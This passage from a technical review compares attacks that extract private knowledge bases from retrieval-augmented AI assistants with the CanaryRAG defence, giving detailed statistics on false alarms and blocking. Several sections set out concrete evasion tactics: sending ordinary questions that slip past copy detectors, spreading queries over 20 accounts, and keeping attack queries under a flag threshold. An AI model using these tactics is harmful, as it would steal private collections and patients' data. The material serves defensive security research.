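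Yao and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on samples from four collections, with four generators. After 1,000 queries, it covered an average of 66.8% of the 1,000 documents in a sample, and 84.4% at best. IKEA averaged 46.1% and RAG-Thief 9.6%. With GPT-4o mini as the generator, RAG-Thief, which demands copies, covered none of the documents, while RAGCrawler covered between 46.5% and 79.9%.

The researchers then built a rival assistant from the stolen answers and asked it other people's questions. They had no suitable questions for the patient conversations. The table shows results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generator.

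| Collection | Covered after 1,000 queries | Queries to cover 70% | Covered after 5,000 queries | Questions the rival answered | Similarity to the original's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 49.4% | 4,040 | 72.5% | 38.4% | 0.610 |
| SciDocs | 66.1% | 1,163 | 93.6% | 38.1% | 0.590 |
| NFCorpus (health) | 79.7% | 595 | 97.7% | 52.6% | 0.699 |
| Patient conversations | 80.7% | 568 | 94.1% | – | – |

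The rival assistant declined about half of the questions or more, so it was far from a full replacement. Broad coverage evidently matters for building such an assistant. IKEA covered 51.3% of SciDocs, but an assistant built from its answers responded to only 1.8% of the questions.

The attack is cheap. The attacker's own language model cost between $0.33 and $0.53 per collection. The target service's fees are extra and likely to be larger. At $20 per 1,000 requests, a price Yao and colleagues quote for a Google search service, covering 70% of the TREC-COVID sample would cost about $81 in fees.

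Two common features of RAG systems gave little protection. Rewriting each question before the search raised RAGCrawler's average coverage with the Llama generator from 69.0% to 74.1%. Searching with several variants of each question left it almost unchanged at 69.5%. Retrieving fewer documents slowed the attack. On TREC-COVID, coverage after 1,000 queries was about 28% when the system retrieved five documents per query and over 60% when it retrieved 20.

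### Copied or covered

How dangerous RAGCrawler looks compared with SNAPRAG depends on the measure. The table shows Coşğun and colleagues' results after 1,000 queries. "Copied" is recovery by the ROUGE-L test, and "covered" is the coverage rate.

| Knowledge base | RAGCrawler, copied | RAGCrawler, covered | SNAPRAG, copied | SNAPRAG, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.1% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
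| Wikipedia | 1.0% | 63.9% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| Neural Bridge | 0.4% | 38.4% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.2% | 73.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| SciDocs | 0.5% | 84.1% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

SNAPRAG scored much higher than RAGCrawler on copying in every system. RAGCrawler scored higher on coverage for Wikipedia and was nearly level with SNAPRAG for BioASQ. Coşğun and colleagues conclude that an attack that collects meaning should not be measured by copying alone.

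The two coverage columns use slightly different rules. An answer to SNAPRAG counts as useful only if the program can extract at least one copied chunk from it, while an answer to RAGCrawler counts if RAGCrawler's own software accepts it. The figures also vary between laboratories. Coşğun and colleagues modelled their last two systems on those of Yao and colleagues, yet RAGCrawler's coverage was 24 percentage points higher on TREC-COVID and 18 points higher on SciDocs than in the original tests.

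Ordinary questions therefore usually extract a collection more slowly than requests to copy it, but they pass the checks that catch copying. SNAPRAG is the greater danger to an unprotected system, while RAGCrawler is probably the greater danger to one that uses CanaryRAG.

### Whether a paraphrased collection is a stolen one

Xie and colleagues deliberately exclude implicit extraction from their threat model. They define the attacker's goal as faithfully reconstructing the knowledge base, and argue that summaries and paraphrases lose detail, structure and order that no later processing can restore. They also call targeted questions an extremely inefficient way to rebuild a large collection.

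The adaptive attacks tested against CanaryRAG included requests to paraphrase, and it detected nearly all attacks in the group containing those requests. This is weak evidence that it would detect IKEA or RAGCrawler, because an instruction to paraphrase can disrupt the oracle model's copying task in a way that a plain question doesn't.

Ordinary questions can reach most of a collection in a practical number of queries, but they are an inefficient way to extract every detail. RAGCrawler needed between 568 and 4,040 queries to cover 70% of 1,000 documents, but a covered document has not necessarily been extracted in full. A 150-word answer that draws on ten 200-word records is only 7.5% as long as those records combined, so an attacker who wants every detail has to return to the same records many times.

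Xie and colleagues also argue that because a generator sometimes invents things, an attacker who sees only a paraphrase can't tell whether it is a faithful summary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly agree. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, they find that existing attacks often fail to isolate knowledge-base content when an answer mixes it with other material.

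An attacker can make it less difficult to tell which answers come from the private documents. To discover an unknown topic, IKEA can optionally ask the target and a model without the documents the same question, then compare their answers. The same comparison could help separate private facts from general knowledge. An attacker could also ask about a fact in several ways and keep only the details that recur, although a model may also repeat details it made up.

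Yao and colleagues reply in effect that an attacker doesn't need the text if the stolen answers are enough to run a rival service. Their similarity scores support this only weakly. *Silent Leaks* compared a model's answers with and without access to the documents and found an average similarity of 0.76 to 0.83, because both answered the same question. The two studies used different collections and models, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the similarity of 0.699 between the rival assistant and the original could come in large part from general knowledge. Yao and colleagues compare their rival only with those built by other attacks.

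*Silent Leaks* has better evidence. One test used a Pokémon encyclopedia, whose contents were mostly new to the language model. An assistant built from the answers to 512 IKEA queries answered 41% to 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while assistants built by two copying attacks that had to get past the same filters answered at most 3% correctly. With the original collection, accuracy was 94% in a separate test. In a medical test, an assistant built from IKEA's answers named the right condition in 38% of cases, compared with 41% for one that used the original documents. These results show that the attack extracts some private knowledge, though accuracy in the Pokémon test was less than half that of the original.

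Which side is right depends on what makes the collection valuable. Xie and colleagues are right about novels, licensed archives, contracts and source code, where the exact wording is the product. An attacker who extracts a summary of every chapter still can't sell the book. They are also mostly right about long technical procedures, where a missing step or a wrong number can make the rest useless.

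Yao and colleagues are right about collections of separate facts, such as fixes for known faults, product data or doctors' experience with a drug. A technician who learns which hotfix solves the storage problem doesn't need the original wording of the ticket. Companies put such facts into RAG systems because short answers drawn from them are useful, and those answers are just as useful to a competitor.

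A single paraphrased sentence can reveal a named patient's diagnosis, so reconstruction hardly matters for personal data. CanaryRAG isn't meant to protect individual facts, so an operator needs another safeguard for those, such as removing names before the documents enter the collection.

### Looking at a user's whole history

A filter that examines one question at a time finds almost nothing suspicious. Yao and colleagues used a language model to check RAGCrawler's queries for suspicious intent, and it flagged 1.07% of them. They conclude that the malicious pattern exists only in the sequence of queries and recommend analysing query provenance, which presumably means tracing how each query grew out of earlier questions and answers. They do not design or test such a defence.

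The operator has one large advantage here. The attacker has to guess at coverage from the answers, but the operator can read it from the retrieval logs while the attack is still going on. For each account, software could track

- how many different chunks the retriever has fetched, and what share of the collection they make up
- how many of the chunks fetched for each new question are new to that user
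- how evenly the questions spread over the collection's topics
- how often a question takes up a term that first appeared in an earlier answer.

IKEA's results suggest that the rate of new chunks could help detect extraction. On the medical collection, 87% of the chunks IKEA retrieved were new, compared with 45% for questions that a language model brainstormed without a strategy. But real users ask questions differently from a brainstorming model, so their rate could be anything.

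*Silent Leaks* reports tests of two detectors. One is a neural network trained on sequences from three attacks and on conversations between people and RAG systems. The other looks for drift in meaning and builds on ControlNET, a firewall for RAG systems. The table shows each detector's true positive rate when it wrongly flags 1% or 10% of harmless cases.

| Attack | Sequence detector, 1% | Sequence detector, 10% | Meaning detector, 1% | Meaning detector, 10% |
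|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| RAG-Thief | 100% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| IKEA | 3% | 24% | 0% | 11% |

Both detectors recognised the copying attacks almost perfectly and were close to useless against IKEA. Suppose ten of a service's 10,000 users run IKEA, and the rates apply per user. At the 10% setting, the sequence detector would flag about 999 honest users and two or three attackers. The attack's designers also built these detectors, so the results don't show the best a defender could do. A detector that used the retrieval logs as well as the questions might do considerably better.

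A detector would still have to distinguish attackers from thorough honest users. A new support engineer may work through every known fault in a month, and an auditor may check each policy in turn. A student revising for an exam looks for gaps in what they know and asks about them, much as RAGCrawler does. These people cover a lot of ground, seldom repeat themselves and follow up terms from earlier answers. They differ from attackers in what they do with the answers afterwards, which the logs don't record.

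Attackers can also disguise their query history. Someone with 20 accounts can send 50 questions from each and combine the answers in a single knowledge graph on their own machine. Analyzing all accounts together might not expose this, because the customers of a busy service will collectively cover most of the collection anyway. An attacker with one account can mix in repeated questions to look less systematic. Evading even an imperfect detector this way takes more queries, twice as many if half of them are repeats.

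Disrupting retrieval is another option, but it also affects honest users. In *Silent Leaks*, replacing a tenth of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones cut IKEA's efficiency on the Pokémon collection from 56% to 13%. It also cut the assistant's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 92% to zero, which is surprising for such a small change. Adding random noise to the choice of documents was less disruptive. It cut IKEA's efficiency on the medical collection from 93% to 55%, but it also reduced the average number of documents retrieved by 21%, which could leave honest users with poorer answers.

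An operator can limit how many different chunks each account may draw on in a month, which avoids having to judge users' intent. This works best where accounts are hard to obtain and most people need only a small part of the collection. For an internal assistant used by engineers who need the whole collection, the limit would have to be so high that one employee could still take most of the content.

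## False alarms, answer quality, computing cost and when to block a user

Every safeguard against extraction makes the system worse for honest users in some way. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that a strict similarity threshold makes the retriever miss chunks that ordinary questions need. CanaryRAG doesn't change retrieval, but it stops the answer whenever it flags a query, so a false alarm leaves a harmless user with part of an answer or none. The operator also pays for a second generation on every query.

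### How often harmless queries raise an alarm

Xie and colleagues put harmless questions to their three test systems and measured false positive rates of 0.13% on the medical system, 0.08% on the Wikipedia system and 0.15% on the biomedical one. At 0.13%, a patient who asks one question a day would lose an answer about once every two years.

They don't state how many questions they asked, but the rates imply a minimum. There must have been at least 741 medical questions, because with fewer, a single false alarm would have rounded to more than 0.13%. By the same reasoning, there were at least 1,177 Wikipedia questions and 646 biomedical ones. Each rate could therefore come from a single false alarm. A rate of 0.13% could mean one alarm in 769 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 0.7%, or 13 alarms in 10,000, with an interval from 0.07% to 0.22%. *Caught in the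 Act(ivation)* (2026), a study of AI agents that leak passwords and keys, reports using 1,000 harmless prompts that resembled the agents' real tasks, including legitimate requests to use tools.

The false alarms must come from the models, because chance matches can't explain them. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), which traces the programs that collect web pages for chatbots, points out that the probability of an accidental match is inversely proportional to the number of possible strings. For a ten-character random string, it is negligible. Either the generator repeated a canary in an ordinary answer or the oracle model failed to copy enough canaries. Xie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms came from each path. The breakdown matters to an operator because repeating the oracle test might clear an alarm caused by a failed copy, but not one caused by a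 canary in the answer.

A detector's false positive rate can also be much higher on unfamiliar data. In *CleanBase* (2026), a study of malicious documents planted in knowledge bases, the ready-made detector PromptGuard flagged 27.9% of clean documents on average. CanaryRAG works differently, but its operator should still measure false alarms on the service's own queries.

Detection rates mean little without their false positive rates. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) compares defences against poisoned documents and finds that those with near-zero miss rates differ more than 100-fold in how often they flag harmless material. It therefore also compares all the defences at a false positive rate of 5%. CanaryRAG detected at least 94% of attacks on the medical system at a false positive rate of 0.13%, but Xie and colleagues don't report how other detectors perform at that rate.

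### Answer quality with and without canaries

The random strings could also make the answers worse without raising an alarm. To test this, Xie and colleagues compared answers with those of human experts using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are token by token. The language model BERT turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Each token in the system's answer is then paired with the most similar token in the expert's answer, and the other way round. If the answer has n tokens a and the expert's reference has m tokens r, then

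precision P = (1/n) Σ max cos(a, r), where the sum runs over the answer's tokens and the maximum over the reference's

recall R = (1/m) Σ max cos(r, a), where the sum runs over the reference's tokens and the maximum over the answer's

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

With CanaryRAG, the average score fell from 0.517 to 0.515 on the medical system, from 0.473 to 0.470 on Wikipedia and from 0.654 to 0.652 on biomedicine. The table compares the defences, with recovery and BERTScore given for the medical system under the Pirates attack. Computation is the average over all three systems, relative to a system with no defence.

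| Defence | Chunks recovered | BERTScore | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 0.517 | 1.00 |
| Re-ranking | 95.0% | 0.518 | 1.06 |
| Summaries | 76.0% | 0.485 | 4.80 |
| RAGFort | 50.2% | 0.493 | 3.25 |
| CanaryRAG | 1.6% | 0.515 | 1.90 |

CanaryRAG beats summaries and RAGFort in all three columns. Xie and colleagues call its trade-off between privacy and utility Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. This is true, but re-ranking is also Pareto optimal because it has the highest BERTScore, so the recovery rates are a stronger argument for CanaryRAG.

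It is hard to say how much a user would notice a drop in BERTScore from 0.517 to 0.485. In *RAGLeak*, undefended systems scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on medical conversations, depending on the generator. That range is almost four times the gap between the best and worst defences here. BERTScore is therefore useful for comparing versions of one system, but not for comparing results between papers.

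BERTScore can also miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the expert's answer is "take it for two weeks" and the system answers "take it for six weeks". If four of the five words match perfectly and "two" and "six" have a similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.96. "Continue for a fortnight" would also be correct but would probably score lower. If random strings occasionally caused the generator to misread a dose, the average score would hardly change.

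False alarms hardly affect the average either. If every blocked answer scored zero, a false positive rate of 0.13% would lower the medical average by 0.0007.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a score that would register both problems. It classifies each answer as correct, wrong or declined, and calculates

score = share correct − 4 × share wrong

The scoring deducts one point for blocking a correct answer and five for giving a wrong answer in place of a correct one. The study also included 18 questions that the documents couldn't answer, each asked three times. OpenAI's system answered these 22% of the time instead of declining, and Google's Gemini did so 98% of the time. An operator could run the same kind of test with and without canaries. To find out what kind of damage the canaries do, it would help to measure faithfulness to the sources, relevance to the question and fluency separately,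 as Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) do in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*.

### Waiting time and computation

CanaryRAG adds little waiting time because the oracle path runs alongside the target path. Xie and colleagues found that answer completion times had almost the same distribution with and without the defence. By contrast, re-ranking and summarising add steps that must finish before the generator can start.

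The output buffers delay the first words of an answer even if the last words arrive on time, so total response time doesn't show this delay.

The total computation still nearly doubles. Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with two H100 graphics processors. The second generation adds no delay if the hardware has spare capacity, but on a busy service the operator would have to buy that capacity or let users wait longer.

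Xie and colleagues claim that CanaryRAG has the lowest "effective" computational overhead. Re-ranking adds only 6%, but they discount it because it barely protects the collection. Summarising is a more informative comparison, since it adds 3.80 times the work of the undefended system, about four times as much as CanaryRAG, which adds 0.90 times.

The relative compute should fall with a larger generator. If the generator did ten times the work and the oracle model stayed the same, the total would drop from 1.90 to about 1.09, provided the small oracle still detected attacks reliably.

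Nearly all the extra computation goes into checking harmless queries. If one query in 10,000 is an attack and CanaryRAG detects 94.1% of attacks, each detected attack takes as much extra computation as answering about 9,600 ordinary questions. Running the oracle path on a random fifth of queries would reduce total computation from 1.90 to about 1.18 times the level without the defense. The target path would still check every query, but based on the published figures, detection of disguised attacks would fall from 95.6% to about 38%. This might be acceptable for a large collection where a few leaked chunks do little harm and the main aim is to identify the attacker.

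### Most flags are false when attacks are rare

A low false positive rate doesn't mean that a flagged query is probably an attack. Suppose a service receives 10,000 queries, one of which is an attack that tries to suppress the canaries. On average, CanaryRAG flags 0.94 attacks and 13.0 harmless queries (0.13% of 9,999), so only about 7% of the flags are real:

0.94 / (0.94 + 13.0) = 0.07

In general, if a share s of all queries are attacks, d is the true positive rate and p the false positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

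s d / (s d + (1 − s) p)

The table shows this share for d = 94.1%.

| Attacks among all queries | p = 0.13% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42% | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 88% | 49% | 16% |

Stopping one answer is a small penalty, and 13 lost answers in 10,000 may be tolerable. Suspending an account is more serious. In the example, an operator who suspended accounts at the first alarm would shut out about 14 honest users for every attacker. Operators therefore have to decide how many alarms to wait for before suspending an account.

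### Blocking after several flags

An extraction attack takes many queries, so its flags pile up on the attacker's account, while a typical honest user gets one only occasionally. Xie and colleagues therefore suggest blocking a user who collects at least k flags within a window of W queries. If each harmless query has the same probability p of a false alarm, independently of the others, the number of false flags X in a window follows a binomial distribution. The probability of blocking an honest user is

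P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(W, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(W − i), summed from i = k to W

C(W, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the W queries raise alarms. For W = 100, the probabilities are as follows.

| Flags before a block, k | p = 0.15% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.0000005 | 0.003 | 0.56 |
| 10 | under 10⁻¹² | 0.00000008 | 0.03 |
| 15 | under 10⁻¹² | under 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |

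If 10,000 honest users each send 100 queries at the highest measured false-alarm rate, 0.15%, a limit of three flags blocks about five of them. A limit of five flags will almost certainly block none.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the false positive rate could be higher in real use, but argue that a modest increase in k would keep wrongful blocks negligible even at 5%. This is too optimistic for a window of 100 queries. An honest user would collect five false flags on average, and k = 10 would still block about 280 of the 10,000 users. Reducing the probability of a wrongful block to below one in a million would require k = 19. The claim is more plausible at a 1% false positive rate, where k = 10 is enough.

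The formula also covers only one window of 100 queries. Someone who sends 1,000 queries goes through ten separate windows, which raises the probability of a wrongful block at p = 0.15% and k = 3 from 0.05% to about 0.5%. The probability is higher still if the software checks the latest 100 queries after each new one, because it can then block a user for three flags that would have been split between two separate windows.

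Waiting for more flags costs little security as long as the detector catches most attacks, because CanaryRAG stops each flagged answer anyway. If it detects each attack query with probability d, the average number that escape before the kth flag is

k (1 − d) / d

At d = 94.1%, this average is 0.3 queries for k = 5 and 1.2 for k = 19. If an attacker finds a wording that escapes detection half the time, the averages rise to 5 and 19.

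An attacker who knows the rule can also try to stay below the limit. With k = 5 and W = 100, they could send four attack queries with every 96 harmless ones and reach five flags only through false alarms. At a miss rate of 5.9%, about one attack query would escape detection for every 420 queries sent. If each escape yielded one new chunk, taking half of a 500-chunk collection would require about 106,000 queries. With k = 19, the attacker could send 18 attack queries per window and would need only about 23,500 queries. A high false positive rate therefore helps attackers, because the operator has to raise the limit to protect honest users.

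### When one user's false alarms cluster

The binomial formula is accurate only if false alarms are independent. People tend to ask related questions in one sitting. *One Retrieval to Cover Them All* (Ratnakar, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such sessions in company support systems, where a single retrieval covers 41% of what a user needs over the session. The paper doesn't study false alarms, but someone working through one task is likely to repeat the same kind of request. If a programmer's request for strictly formatted data disrupts the oracle model once, the next 20 such requests may do so too. A user may also resend a blocked question several times and be flagged each time.

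Suppose, as an extreme case, that 99% of users never raise a false alarm and the remaining 1% raise one with 15% of their queries. The overall rate is still 0.15%. With 10,000 users, W = 100 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.005 wrongful blocks, but the operator would block nearly all of the 100 users who raise false alarms. Raising k to 10 would still block about 94 of them.

An average false positive rate doesn't show whether false alarms are spread evenly across users or concentrated among a few. The operator needs the number of flags per user, and could collect it by running CanaryRAG for a few weeks without suspending anyone. If a few users account for most of the flags, someone can look at their queries and find out why. Counting repeated attempts at the same question as one flag would also help, but an attacker could exploit this by making small changes to one query, so the software would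 still have to block each flagged answer.

The operator can also try milder responses before suspending an account. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* describes a system that keeps a running estimate of how much a conversation has leaked. When the total reaches 90% of a set budget, the system removes the suspicious parts of the output, and at 100% it blocks the output. With CanaryRAG, the operator could limit an account to a few queries an hour after three flags and have a person review it before suspending it, because slowing an honest user's account down for a day does much less harm than closing it.

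### Attackers with several accounts

A limit per account doesn't detect cooperation between accounts. With k = 5, an attacker with 20 accounts can send four attack queries from each, 80 in total, without triggering a block. The attacker can then repeat this in each new window.

The operator can count flags by customer, payment method or network address as well as by account. This catches careless attackers, but it can also group employees of one company who share an address and whose queries are unrelated.

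An operator can count alarms across the whole service without linking accounts. At a false alarm rate of 0.13%, CanaryRAG should raise about 13 false alarms in 10,000 harmless queries, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 if the alarms are independent. Another 75 or so alarms from the 20 accounts would stand out. The total wouldn't identify the attacker, but it would give the operator a reason to check the flagged queries for similar wording or recently opened accounts. A new feature that encourages users to request strict formats could cause a similar jump, so a person would still have to read the queries.

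### Users who need the exact wording

CanaryRAG detects copying, so it will treat many requests for exact quotations as attacks. Xie and colleagues exclude public texts such as laws, but some users of private collections, such as a lawyer who needs a clause from a client's contract, are also entitled to the exact words.

For these users, the false positive rate could be close to 98.2%, the rate at which the target path alone detected plain demands for copies. If one harmless query in 100 asks for an exact quotation and CanaryRAG flags 98.2% of them, the overall false positive rate rises to 1.1%, even if the other queries keep their rate of 0.13%. With one attack in 10,000 queries, fewer than 1% of flagged queries would then be attacks. A short phrase from the middle of a sentence might not be flagged, because the canaries are at the beginnings of sentences, but a complete clause or procedure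 probably would be.

Copying can also make answers more accurate. Long and colleagues examined six models' answers to 839 questions with supplied documents and found that the models that copied more tended to make fewer unsupported statements. Six models are too few to show that copying was the cause. The researchers then trained models on 365 examples to prefer copying. These models were 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method on a test of whether a model follows the supplied text even when it contradicts what the model has learned.

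An operator who adopted such a model would probably see more canaries in ordinary answers. The model might also make extraction easier, since *LeakDojo* finds that making answers more faithful to the retrieved text can increase the risk of leakage.

Before installing CanaryRAG, the operator can estimate how serious the conflict will be by measuring how much ordinary answers copy. Long and colleagues use two measures. If an answer A contains copied fragments f, then

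coverage = Σ |f| / |A|

density = Σ |f|² / |A|

where |·| is length in tokens. A 20-token answer that copies one run of ten tokens has a coverage of 0.5 and a density of 5. If it copies ten single tokens from different places, the coverage is still 0.5, but the density is only 0.5. High density in ordinary answers is a warning that the generator often reproduces whole passages, and with them the canaries.

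If an operator has both public and private documents, the software can leave the public ones unmarked. It inserts the canaries after retrieval, so it can use a label on each document to decide which chunks to mark. It would also have to choose a marked chunk for the oracle path, and skip that path if the retriever fetched only public text.

For private documents, the software could check the user's permissions. If an employee is already allowed to open a manual in the company's document system, quoting it reveals nothing new. The software could then remove the canaries from the answer and log the event instead of stopping the generator. The permission check wouldn't stop someone using a stolen password, so the operator would still need to limit how much text one account can copy.

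A better solution is to separate quotation from generation. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system for research papers that returns only exact passages. A small classifier marks the words in a retrieved chunk that are relevant to the question. The software then displays those words from the source, so no language model can alter them.

A private service could offer such quotations beside its ordinary answers. The generator would write an explanation from marked chunks, and CanaryRAG would check it for copying as usual. If the user asked for the exact wording and had permission to read the document, separate software would copy the passage from the unmarked original. This text would never pass through the generator, so it would contain no canaries. The query would have to go to the quotation software first, because a request for an exact copy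 could still trigger an alarm in the target path. The software would also record which passages it had released to each user.

Choosing the right passage is still difficult. Recski and colleagues tested their classifier on 100 pairs of questions and chunks. It achieved an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100 for selecting the same words as human annotators, compared with 48.7 for the best large language model they tested. An engineer who needs a complete procedure should therefore be able to open the whole section rather than rely on the classifier's selection.

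The quotation function would itself be a way to extract the collection, so it needs a limit. A limit on words is harder to get around than a limit on passages, because passages vary widely in length. For one question, the annotators selected 92 characters from a chunk of about 4,700, and 1,447 of 1,902 from another chunk. An account limited to copying 2,000 words a day would need almost seven years to copy half of a 10-million-word collection. An employee who needed more for a particular task could ask for a higher limit.
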